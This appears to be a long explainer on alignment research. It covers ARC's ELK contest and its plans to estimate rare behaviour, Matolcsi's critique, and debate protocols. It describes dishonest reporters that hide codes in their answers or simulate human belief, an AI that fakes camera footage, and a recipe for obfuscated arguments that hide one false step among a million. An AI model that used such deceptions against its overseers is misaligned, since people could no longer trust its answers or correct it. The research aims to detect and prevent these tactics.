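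- ARC received 197 proposals.
- It awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000.
- It gave 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, which brought the total to $274,000.

The prizes averaged a little under $8,000, and nobody received the $50,000 prize. ARC sorted about 90% of the entries into families and had a counterexample or an objection for every family. Most entries explored approaches ARC had also considered, and ARC admitted it had underestimated how much the entries would converge.

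The most popular winning idea was to reward the reporter for being useful to a second AI system, which reads the reporter's answers and tries to guess the predictor's state. Honest answers should help the second system a lot, because they contain facts that the camera missed.

A dishonest reporter can hide a code in its wording. For example, it could say "The diamond is there" for one internal state and "yes, it's there" for another. Several entrants blocked this by allowing only short answers and checking them for consistency. ARC responded that the reporter could instead hide the code in its answers about facts people can't check. If nobody knows what is happening on the dark side of the moon, the reporter can give whatever description fits the code. Developers could avoid questions about the moon, but whenever tampering is possible, people can't settle many other facts from the video,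 including whether anyone tampered. ARC gave these entries prizes because it wasn't sure that a reporter could always do this with little computation, which it called a substantive extra assumption.

Sam Marks proposed penalising answers that change abruptly between similar situations. For example, a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, moving faster on each attempt until, on the tenth, the whole movement falls between two frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are nearly identical, and so are the direct translator's answers, but the human simulator's answer changes from "theft" to "all is well". The penalty only helps if similar situations look similar inside the predictor. A predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences could reverse the meaning of one by inserting the word "not", which is a tiny change to its internal state.

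Other winners proposed developing the reporter and the predictor together, in small steps. When the predictor is very simple, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer questions, and slightly adjusting an honest reporter at each step should be easier than replacing it with a human simulator. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers are optimistic for much the same reason, since they expect a system that becomes honest early in training to stay honest.

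ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, completely different way of predicting the world, giving it very little weight at first and then gradually more. The predictor changes smoothly, but the reporter needs an entirely new translation as soon as the second method appears, and a human simulator may be easier to add than that translation.

The contest narrowed the problem, but its proposals still failed under the worst-case standard. By the end, a bad reporter had to meet more demanding conditions than in the 2021 report, and some of the counterexamples depended on the predictor happening to work in an unfavorable way.

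### Experiments on real models

Other groups have tried to extract the knowledge inside existing language models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has a project on ELK that builds on Contrastive Consistent Search, a method by Collin Burns and colleagues. The method searches a network's internal activity for a signal that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, as truth does. It needs no labels from people, so it can't learn their labeling mistakes.

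However, the vault owner's beliefs are just as consistent as the truth. The owner also gives "the diamond is there" and "the diamond is not there" opposite values, so a signal that tracks human belief would pass the same test. Christiano and colleagues had looked at more elaborate consistency checks in 2021 and suspected that a bad reporter could always find some way to pass, though they said their argument was far from watertight.

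A November 2025 study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* evaluates methods for getting honest answers from models and for detecting lies. The researchers used a varied set of dishonest "model organisms", which are models built with a particular fault in order to study it.

In experiments of this kind, researchers have to know which statements are lies to grade a lie detector, but in the hard case of ELK nobody knows the answers. Researchers can imitate that case by withholding the answers from whoever trains the reporter, but the hidden facts are still ones that people can state and check. They can't easily test a method on an effect in transistors that no human has discovered. A method that does well on dishonest models might be very useful under the empirical standard, but ARC would still want to know why it should keep working.

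### Explaining the prediction instead of translating it

ARC itself began looking for a way to determine why the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond, instead of training a reporter to describe what the predictor knows.

Normally, the predictor predicts an image of a diamond because there is a diamond in front of the camera. If it one day predicts the same image for a different reason, a detector could raise an alarm. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. The approach is attractive because nobody has to put the predictor's concepts into words, which avoids the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator. The owner would learn not to trust the video, though not what had gone wrong.

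For this to work, "reason" needs an exact meaning. Mathematical proof is too strict a standard for something as untidy as a neural network, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to heuristic arguments, which are estimates that treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. ARC described its 2022 paper on the subject, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, as dealing with an open problem central to its approach to ELK.

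Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, show how such an argument works. Near one billion, about one number in 21 is prime. If N and N + 2 were unrelated, both would be prime for about one N in 430. But N and N + 2 are either both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate, and other similar connections adjust it further. This doesn't prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, but mathematicians find it convincing.

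ARC believes that every surprising mathematical pattern has an explanation like this, not much longer than the statement of the pattern. It calls this the no-coincidence principle. Since a neural network is a large calculation, the principle should cover whatever a network does. The explanation might be as long as the network and just as unreadable, but only a computer would need to use it.

### The matching sampling principle

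By 2025, ARC had settled on the more concrete goal of using a network's structure to estimate how often it behaves in a given way, and doing this better than sampling can. Sampling, the usual method, means running the network on many random inputs and counting how often the behavior occurs. It doesn't work for rare disasters, because they are unlikely to show up in the sample.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates this with a disaster that requires three independent events, each with a one-in-a-million chance. All three occur together in about 1 in 10¹⁸ runs, so sampling would take around that many runs to observe the disaster. Someone who knows about the three events can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which takes roughly three million runs.

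The general claim is the matching sampling principle. Let M be a type of network, with weights θ, that takes two inputs, c and x. The question is what M outputs on average over x, for a given c. The principle holds that there is an estimator G for each type of network, and a short explanation π for each set of weights, such that for every tolerance ε:

1. G takes no longer than running the network about 1/ε² times.
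2. G is at least as accurate as sampling would be with that many runs, on average over c:
   E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))]
3. G is mechanistic.

E stands for an average and Var for a variance. If ε is 0.01, for example, G has as much time as 10,000 runs of the network take. The explanation π may be about as long as the list of weights. Without the extra input c, π could contain only the correct answer, and G could output it. Choosing c at random prevents this because π then has to help with a whole range of questions.

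"Mechanistic" is defined only informally. Roughly, it means that G may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a simple argument says that a network outputs 0 on average, and G then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. G's estimate has to be 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs, because the tests change the estimate only for those 100 inputs and leave it at 0 for the rest. This restriction is meant to help with a model that behaves well in every test and badly afterwards, since G never uses good behaviour in tests as evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

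ARC nevertheless expects G to keep up with sampling, because there should always be a structural reason for what sampling finds. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 in 49% of cases when a simple argument predicts 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. The reason could be that only ten of the bits matter and the output is 1 for slightly fewer than half of their settings. Given an explanation that identifies those ten bits, G can check all 1,024 settings and get the exact figure.

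Developers can't use an explanation that nobody can find, so ARC also has a version in which a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, in about the same amount of time. This could double the cost of training, an increase ARC considers small.

### What works in 2026, and what doesn't yet

The best result so far concerns untrained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, with random weights.

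The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and works out the distribution of values at each layer in turn, without running the network on any input. For a single artificial neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero, this is a textbook calculation. If the incoming values follow a standard bell curve, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. A whole network is harder because the neurons' outputs are related to one another, and the method has to track the most important of these relations.

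For a network of width n and a fixed depth, the time needed grows in proportion to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. ARC tested networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256. Its best algorithms beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation for the same accuracy. With about as much computation as N samples would take, their error was sometimes below 30% for events a hundred times rarer than one in N, which sampling would normally miss.

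These figures count arithmetic operations. In actual running time, the algorithms were often slower than sampling, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise them for the hardware. They also perform worse on deeper networks, and matching sampling on networks whose depth grows with their width is still an open problem.

None of this applies to trained networks yet. In a random network, the values at each layer stay close to a bell curve, so the estimator only has to track a few simple deviations from it. Training can make more complicated deviations important, and the estimator would then need advice about which ones to track. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the advice each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

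In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), speaking only for himself, goes through the rest of the plan and acknowledges that it is uneven. ARC still has no clear definition of "mechanistic". He describes the work on finding structure in trained networks as largely half-baked thoughts, because ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. He says continued failure to find good toy examples would be a huge red flag.

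Identifying a network's structure after training may be impossible in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does, and a network's weights could in principle be scrambled in the same way. ARC proposes instead to watch the whole training process and record each new structure as it appears.

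Mechanistic anomaly detection is the least developed part of the plan. Nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. The researcher writes that he can't begin to explain how it would work and doubts that his colleagues can either, though many of them remain optimistic. It was meant to let the vault's owner know when to distrust the camera, but ARC has mostly set it aside while it studies the more basic question of why models perform well in the first place.

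The basic questions are at least much easier to share. The Alignment Research Center has launched a contest with AIcrowd, a competition platform, to improve its estimates for random networks. The judges of the 2022 contest had to make many fuzzy decisions about which ideas deserved a prize, but an estimate can be checked against the true average.

### Matolcsi's critique

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed in the plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he puts the chance that the ambitious version of the agenda works at about 0%, and reports that his former colleagues usually said 10–20%. He compares the project to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool and another paving the road in New York. The first team represents the work on tiny networks, and the second represents the discussions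 of how to use explanations that nobody has yet.

Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and the real reasons lie in American history. An explanation of the model has to treat this pattern as a brute fact. But if it can treat any pattern in the data that way, it can do the same with "the model behaves nicely when asked to", and then it explains nothing that matters for safety. Matolcsi saw no way to decide which patterns an explanation should be allowed to treat as brute facts.

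He didn't think that limiting the search's budget would automatically separate what the model knows from what it doesn't. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. A search rewarded for deeper explanations might spend its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the model doesn't know, and never reach the part where the model is deceiving someone.

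Another of his objections involves explaining events by somebody's goals, as people often do. There is food in the shop, for example, because the staff are competent and want to stock the shelves. The camera's picture in the vault could be explained in the same way. The camera will show a diamond because the AI system is competent and wants it to. This explanation holds whether the system guards the diamond or fakes the video.

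ARC wants to build its explanation throughout training, but a developer may be improving a model that it first trained years earlier. As Matolcsi understood it, ARC might then have to ask the developer to retrain the model from scratch.

A researcher who had since returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now requires an explanation for anything that happens inside a purely computational system. It accepts brute facts only in data from the outside world, and prefers simple ones. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. The budget problem also mostly disappears, because a single explanation now covers the network's whole structure, and the estimator handles unimportant details by spending more time on them.

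This makes the plan more ambitious, as the researcher acknowledged, and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond. His broader complaint still has some merit, because ARC has only begun to work out how to handle real data, which any model worth worrying about will have learned from.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the plan as two bets. The first, which he thinks very likely to hold, is that everything a computer does has a good explanation. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, and he gives this less than even odds. The history of mathematics offers some encouragement, because people have usually managed to explain by hand the patterns they found by hand. But gradient descent finds far more complicated patterns, and ARC needs it to find their explanations too.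 If this fails, Christiano sees a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

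## Why can a debater fail to find the flaw in a false argument?

Debate is meant to uncover the same hidden knowledge as ARC's work on ELK, but it uses a second model to search for it. The two models have the same knowledge, and each is rewarded for exposing the other's mistakes.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described a game that they had found while trying to understand amplification better:

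1. Two models read a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

Suppose two models debate where the judge should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska model points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali model replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one model has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

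The judge never hears about the beaches or the average temperature in February. A full comparison would be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows only one path through it. Each model steers the debate towards its opponent's weakest point, so if both play well, that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur at Go can't evaluate a professional's moves, but can count the score at the end of a game and see who is probably stronger.

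Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, training should push both models towards the truth, because a model that lies would lose. Developers could then use a trained model's opening answer without running the debate.

Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue like this, so the experiment in the paper used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each picture. With six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and one for a wrong digit, the right digit won 88.9% of the time. Both debaters could see the whole picture, so the experiment tested what happens when debaters have more information than the judge, not whether they can miss a flaw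 in an argument. Researchers have since trained language models by debate on mathematics problems, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes.

### What a judge could decide in theory

The paper's theoretical case comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. They worked out which yes-or-no questions H could settle with different amounts of help.

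- If H answers alone, it can settle the questions in the class P.
- If a model offers a solution and H only has to check it, H can settle the questions in NP.
- If a second model may reply, the answer to a question q is yes when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. In words, the first model has some statement x that survives every possible reply y. This takes H a step beyond NP.
- If the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, H can settle everything in PSPACE.

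PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps. The theorem in the 2018 paper is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which the best play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer.

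A weak judge can catch a false claim about how many primes there are below 1,000. There are 168, but suppose a debater called Alice claims 170. The rules make her give a figure for each half of the range, and she says 95 below 500 and 75 above. Her opponent Bob knows that the upper half contains 73, so he picks that half, and Alice has to split it again. After about ten rounds, she is defending the claim that a particular number is prime when it isn't. The judge only has to add pairs of figures and test that one number.

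Bob's part is much harder than the judge's. If the range covers every number of up to 100 binary digits, the debate still takes only about 100 rounds, but in the first round Bob has to know how many of 2⁹⁹ numbers are prime. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so it takes for granted that Bob can do this.

Irving and colleagues called their PSPACE result an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They hoped trained models would have clever ways of thinking about huge problems and could break down whichever part was in dispute for the judge.

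### Rehearsing the game with people

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debate experiments their team ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people standing in for the models. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One problem asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other had to defend a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading.

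Free-form debates were far from reliable, even when bright, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or take control of the conversation by asking another. So the team repeatedly ran debates, studied how the dishonest debater succeeded, and changed the rules. This was ordinary engineering, although the plan allowed for a negative result, ideally a clearly defined problem that would show why debate couldn't work for some kinds of question.

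Workers hired online as judges often paid little attention or reasoned badly, so the team tested them. To qualify, a judge had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. The team wanted judges who would read carefully but couldn't work out the answer for themselves.

By December 2020, when Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, took stock, the game had a rule against each of the tactics they had met:

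| Tactic | How it worked | Rule that countered it |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The debater dodges questions about the weak part of an argument. | Debaters list separate claims, and the next round covers only one disputed claim. |
| Misleading implication | Every claim is true, but together they suggest the wrong answer. | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer. |
| Ambiguity | A phrase changes its meaning to suit the moment. | Debaters can cross-examine an earlier copy of their opponent. |
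| Looping | The debater keeps returning to the same question so that the debate never ends. | Choosing the next topic costs points. |
| Overconfidence | The debater claims 99.99% certainty where 98% is right, and usually looks better. | A scoring rule punishes confident mistakes heavily. |

The iceberg problem shows why cross-examination was needed. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, which spills over. The debater said "the iceberg" meant only the ice if the opponent attacked the claim about sinking, but the ice and the air together if the opponent attacked the claim about spilling. Cross-examination lets the opponent question a saved copy of the debater from the moment the phrase first appeared. That copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. Since people can't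 be copied, the team suggested that human debaters use a teammate who had read only that far. In theory, cross-examination extended debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check.

When two physicists each tell a layperson that the other has made a mistake, the layperson doesn't know whose claim to follow up, but the physicists do. Making debaters give up points to choose the topic is a way to use their knowledge of where the mistake is, as Barnes told AXRP in 2021. An honest debater can give up points several times to steer towards a real mistake, then win them back when it comes to light. A dishonest debater who does the same never recovers the points, because there is no real mistake to find.

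### The tactic that no rule stopped

Barnes argued both sides of one of the physics problems, which was about which of two pipes squirts water farther. Ignoring friction, they must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could make a respectable case for one pipe using Bernoulli's principle, that the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster. Barnes was fairly sure this case was wrong but couldn't say where the flaw was.

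A judge who preferred the perpetual motion argument because it is simpler would be weighing two large arguments against each other, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

The same thing happens with the primes if Bob loses his unlimited computing power. Suppose both debaters can count short ranges exactly but only estimate long ones. Alice overstates the total by eight and splits the excess evenly between the two halves. Both figures look reasonable to Bob, so he has to guess which half to pursue. Each guess leaves behind about half of the remaining errors. After three rounds, the range under discussion contains about one error, and after twenty, Bob's chance of reaching an error is about 1 in 130,000. Alice will probably be telling the truth about the last number, in which case she wins.

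Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is a false argument split into so many plausible steps that neither debater can find the wrong one. Others had already warned that the best play in a debate might take too much computation. Barnes and Christiano added that people can often build such arguments in ordinary language, about ordinary physics, without the result looking strange.

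Their recipe starts with an answer the debater has to defend, true or not. The debater looks for a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest person would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it, and defends each of those points in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough convenient false assumptions to make the answer easy to defend.

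### One false step in a million

A version in formal logic shows precisely how the error gets lost. In logic, "X implies Y" is false only if X is true and Y is false. Let F be a claim that both debaters know to be false. Alice picks a statement A that neither of them can settle, with a 50% chance of being true, and defends F with two claims:

- A
- A implies F

Because F is false, exactly one of the claims "A" and "A implies F" is false. The error is in "A" if A is false, and in "A implies F" if A is true. Bob knows that one of the claims must be wrong, but he can do no better than toss a coin to choose between them.

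Alice now splits each claim again, using two more unsettled statements, B and C. She defends A with "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A". She defends "A implies F" in the same way, with C in place of B. There are now four claims, and which one is false depends on facts that nobody in the debate knows:

| A | B or C | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | B implies A |
| False | B is false | (B implies A) implies A |
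| True | C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
| True | C is false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |

The clumsy wording ensures that the whole tree always contains exactly one error. If Alice had defended A with plain "B" and "B implies A", B could be false even when A was true, and Bob would have an extra error to find. With "B implies A" as the supporting claim, every statement beneath a true statement is also true.

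After 20 levels of splitting each claim in two, the tree has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 claims at the bottom, one of them false. A judge who checks 1,000 of these at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one, and would have to check more than half a million for an even chance. A debate that follows one path finds it only if Bob guesses right 20 times in a row. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the opponent in this position "can do no better than random guessing". Alice has to invent only 20 splits, because nobody looks at the branches the debate doesn't take.

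The earlier rules don't help Bob. He can accept a penalty to choose the next topic, but he doesn't know which one to choose. Cross-examination forces Alice to be consistent, but she already is. The scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities, but at the bottom of the tree Alice says a claim is certainly true, Bob says it is 99.9999% likely to be true, and the judge nearly always finds that it is true.

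### RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano introduce the problem with an example about RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that are extremely hard to find. The debaters have to say whether the number has any prime factors smaller than itself.

The honest debater runs a standard test, which shows that the number is not prime without revealing its factors, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims:

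- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

X is chosen so that the two claims look equally likely. The honest debater knows that at least one is false, but anyone who could always say which one could factor RSA-2048 in roughly a thousand questions, by moving X and asking again until only one candidate was left. So the honest debater has to say, "I don't know which of your steps is wrong, but one of them is." The dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test is reliable.

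*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory of debate, describes the same trick with more pieces. The dishonest debater splits the possible factors into many ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false, and the opponent can only check the ranges one by one.

Barnes and Christiano don't believe this example would defeat debate. A proof that a primality test works is fairly short, and a mistake in it would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. If an opponent can't find a mistake, the judge has some reason to trust the proof, but failing to find a factor is very little evidence that none exists. An honest debater could probably explain this to a judge, and the rules could ban arguments that rely on factoring. A reader similarly asked why the judge couldn't simply check every step of the honest side's argument.

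### Why the judge can't tell the difference

The physics arguments worried Barnes and Christiano more. They built false arguments about the iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, and could not easily find the mistake in any of them without checking every step. At the early branches, neither half of the argument looked more suspicious than the other.

Honest arguments in the same format looked much like the false ones. Two written out for comparison already had about 30 steps each, with less than half of the argument written down. In places, the honest debater answered nearly 100% and the opponent answered 96%, so the judge needed to be at least 99% sure to favour the right side, which is a lot to expect of someone who doesn't know physics. Small doubts also add up, so if each of 30 independent steps is 99% certain, the whole argument is only about 74% certain.

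The judge sees a long, complicated argument. One debater says it is sound, while the other says it contains a mistake but can't say where. Any step the judge checks turns out to be fine. If the judge must accept any argument in which nobody has found a mistake, obfuscated arguments win. If the judge must reject such arguments, a dishonest debater can defeat any long honest argument just by claiming that it contains a hidden mistake.

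Barnes and Christiano looked for another way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. An obfuscated argument doesn't follow the reasoning that led anyone to the conclusion, but often an honest one doesn't either, because an expert who relied on intuition has to spell out a different, longer argument for a layperson.

One reader suggested holding a debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but expected the honest debater's reasons to be hard to defend. For example, a physicist who has worked on many similar problems may feel that a certain approach always makes things messy. The physicist may well be right, but a judge can't check that feeling.

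The flaw in a false argument is much harder to find if the argument could not survive a few mistakes. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must fail to support it, so Bob would catch her about 96% of the time by checking ten at random. If she says that only 50 do, a single paper that fails to support the claim would overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Newer protocols try to keep such fragile arguments out of the debate.

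The experimental evidence is thin. Barnes told AXRP that the team had not robustly shown that dishonest debaters can produce these arguments at will. The team had written a number of them, looked them over and concluded that a practised debater could probably get good at it. Barnes could sometimes sense that an argument about mechanics was fishy, but expected to have no such sense in quantum physics. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the mistakes, Barnes said that nobody had tested this systematically. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) write in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the earlier work and is probably where some debates will end up. The tactic did come out of real attempts to win, but a handful of arguments by people who were looking for weaknesses can't show how often trained models would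 find it.

The theoretical problem doesn't depend on those experiments, but a reader of the 2024 post saw some hope because the construction is demanding. The liar has to spread the error thinly over a great many steps, which is easy with prime factors but may be hard for most questions. If researchers could recognise the questions where it is easy, they could avoid using debate on them.

### From PSPACE to MA

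Debaters that are real computer programs have limited computing resources. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, short for Merlin-Arthur. In this class, Merlin, who may be very powerful, writes a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time using some random choices. Arthur has a small probability of being wrong.

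Under PSPACE and NEXP, a debate was supposed to be able to settle a question whose full justification was exponentially long, because the debaters would only have to show the judge one path through it. In MA, the whole proof has to be short enough to write out. A model could plausibly write a justification of 10,000 steps and have another model, trained to imitate a human judge, check every step. But a tree with 40 levels has about a trillion steps at the bottom, which is too many to write out.

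Developers who can check that many steps may not need the elaborate game. One reader proposed making both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate starts, so that the honest one can look for a bad passage and quote it. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but covers only arguments short enough to write down. Debate could still help people check far more than they could read alone, but they couldn't rely on it for arguments that are large compared with the computing power used to train the model.

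Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can often be 90% sure of something, with good reason, even when they could never write down an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. Experts have concepts that the layperson lacks, and they trust those concepts because of long experience.

A trained model may be in the same position. Suppose it relies on a rule of thumb that worked throughout its training. In a debate, it could claim that the rule did well on both the first and second halves of the training data, and let its opponent challenge either claim. But neither debater has kept the rule's results on each example, since a model that learns efficiently discards those details. The debate can't get past the first split, even though the rule may be excellent.

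The team had considered whether a rule change could fix each failure, and decided that none could fix this one. Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. Researchers could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find mistakes, or find grounds for trusting what a model has learned from data without arguing over each case. Christiano was already trying the second approach with imitative generalization. Barnes, who had stopped working on debate by then, told AXRP that it had turned out significantly less powerful than they had hoped and would need another piece.

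### The same fault in iterated amplification

This can happen in IDA even if nobody lies. Barnes described the IDA equivalent of an obfuscated argument as splitting a question into smaller ones, including some that the model can't answer.

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a very large number is prime, and asks each of a million copies of the model whether the number has a factor in a different range. The copies can't find factors of numbers this large. But "no" is the right answer for nearly every range, so it is a good guess for any one of them. The overseer gets a million noes and concludes that the number is prime, and developers train the next model to say so.

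A better overseer would have used a primality test. For many questions, though, the overseer can't tell by looking whether a way of splitting the question is good or bad. According to Barnes, a tree of questions that leads to the wrong answer can look just like one that leads to the right answer until somebody unpacks the whole tree, and IDA exists because that would take too much work.

This is probably the limit on the tree of questions that Christiano mentioned in November 2021. Barnes had planned a separate post about the IDA version of the problem, but a reader later looked for it and couldn't find it.

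## How much of the debate problem have new protocols solved?

Barnes and Christiano had left open the possibility that debaters could reliably locate mistakes within some restricted class of arguments. Researchers have since published three debate protocols that each define such a class. All three come with proofs that hold only for arguments with a particular structure.

### Doubly-efficient debate

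A liar can't hide an error in the unwritten part of an argument if nothing is left unwritten. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, built a protocol on this idea:

1. Alice writes out her whole argument step by step, including every judgement a person would have to make along the way.
2. Bob reads all of it, and either accepts it or points to one step that he says is wrong.
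3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

One of their examples is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice decides which studies have a clear flaw in their methods and quotes the text that supports each decision. If Bob objects to her treatment of one study, people judge that study without looking at the others.

An honest debater wins this game even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. A person could judge every step, so Bob can predict the right judgement for each one and compare it with what Alice wrote. The RSA-2048 trick fails because Alice would have to write out the work showing that each range contains no factor, and there are far too many candidates for her to do that.

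People don't always agree, so the paper includes a version of the protocol for noisy judgements. Alice might say that 75% of people would find a flaw in a certain study. If Bob objects, a sample of people vote, and Alice wins if the share is close enough to 75%. Small errors in many such figures could add up, so the proof limits their effect. If no judgement's probability shifts by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most K points. The number of human answers needed grows with K², but not with the length of the argument. With the constants in the published protocol, however, a single disputed step takes millions of answers even when K is 1.

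The main burden falls on Alice. An AI system defending a piece of software would have to document why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. Barnes and Christiano had already said debate could handle arguments like these, which are short enough to write down. The 2023 protocol's improvement is that a person has to read very little of them.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a computation with about a million elementary steps, the judge needs to read only 23 bits, of which 20 identify the step Bob points to and three are for checking it. But this result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find a flawed step if there is one. It therefore doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, where the difficulty is finding the flaw rather than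 saving the judge's time.

### Prover-estimator debate

In the original recursive game, Bob had to pick out the false claim, and a skilled liar could make sure he had no idea which one it was. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave the job of finding an error to Alice instead:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits her claim into a few smaller ones.
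3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. Alice chooses one of them and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
5. They split that claim in turn, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice earns points if Bob's probability is wrong in the direction she named, and more points the further off it is. She can also earn them earlier if his probabilities for the smaller claims are inconsistent with the one he gave for the larger claim. The stakes rise with each round, so Bob can't gain by lying early and switching to honest answers just before the end.

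Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can now say that exactly one of the ten is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. He then gives each claim a 90% chance of being true while remaining certain that they aren't all true. Alice can do no better than choose a claim at random, and she will probably pick a true one, where Bob's 90% is off by only ten points. If she uses the same kind of argument again one level down, his error shrinks to about one point.

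Unfortunately, a dishonest Bob can give the same answer to an honest argument. Suppose all ten claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. Bob says that one is false, though he can't say which. Alice knows this is a lie, but she can only point to a claim he rated at 90% that deserved 100%, so she earns almost as little as the dishonest Alice did. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't tell true from false when the argument is this fragile, and it rejects both.

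An honest Alice therefore needs an argument whose conclusion can hold despite some errors. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. In the ten-claim argument, a 10% chance of error in each part can make the conclusion certain to be wrong, so ρ is 10. Arguments that tolerate errors better have a lower ρ. For software, Alice might offer many overlapping tests, so that Bob's doubts about any one of them hardly affect the conclusion.

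If Alice has a stable argument and can answer every smaller question in it, she will score at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the number of levels. If she answers only 90% of questions correctly, a good enough Bob can limit her to about 90% of that score, whether or not her arguments are stable. Developers could therefore tell from her score whether training had worked.

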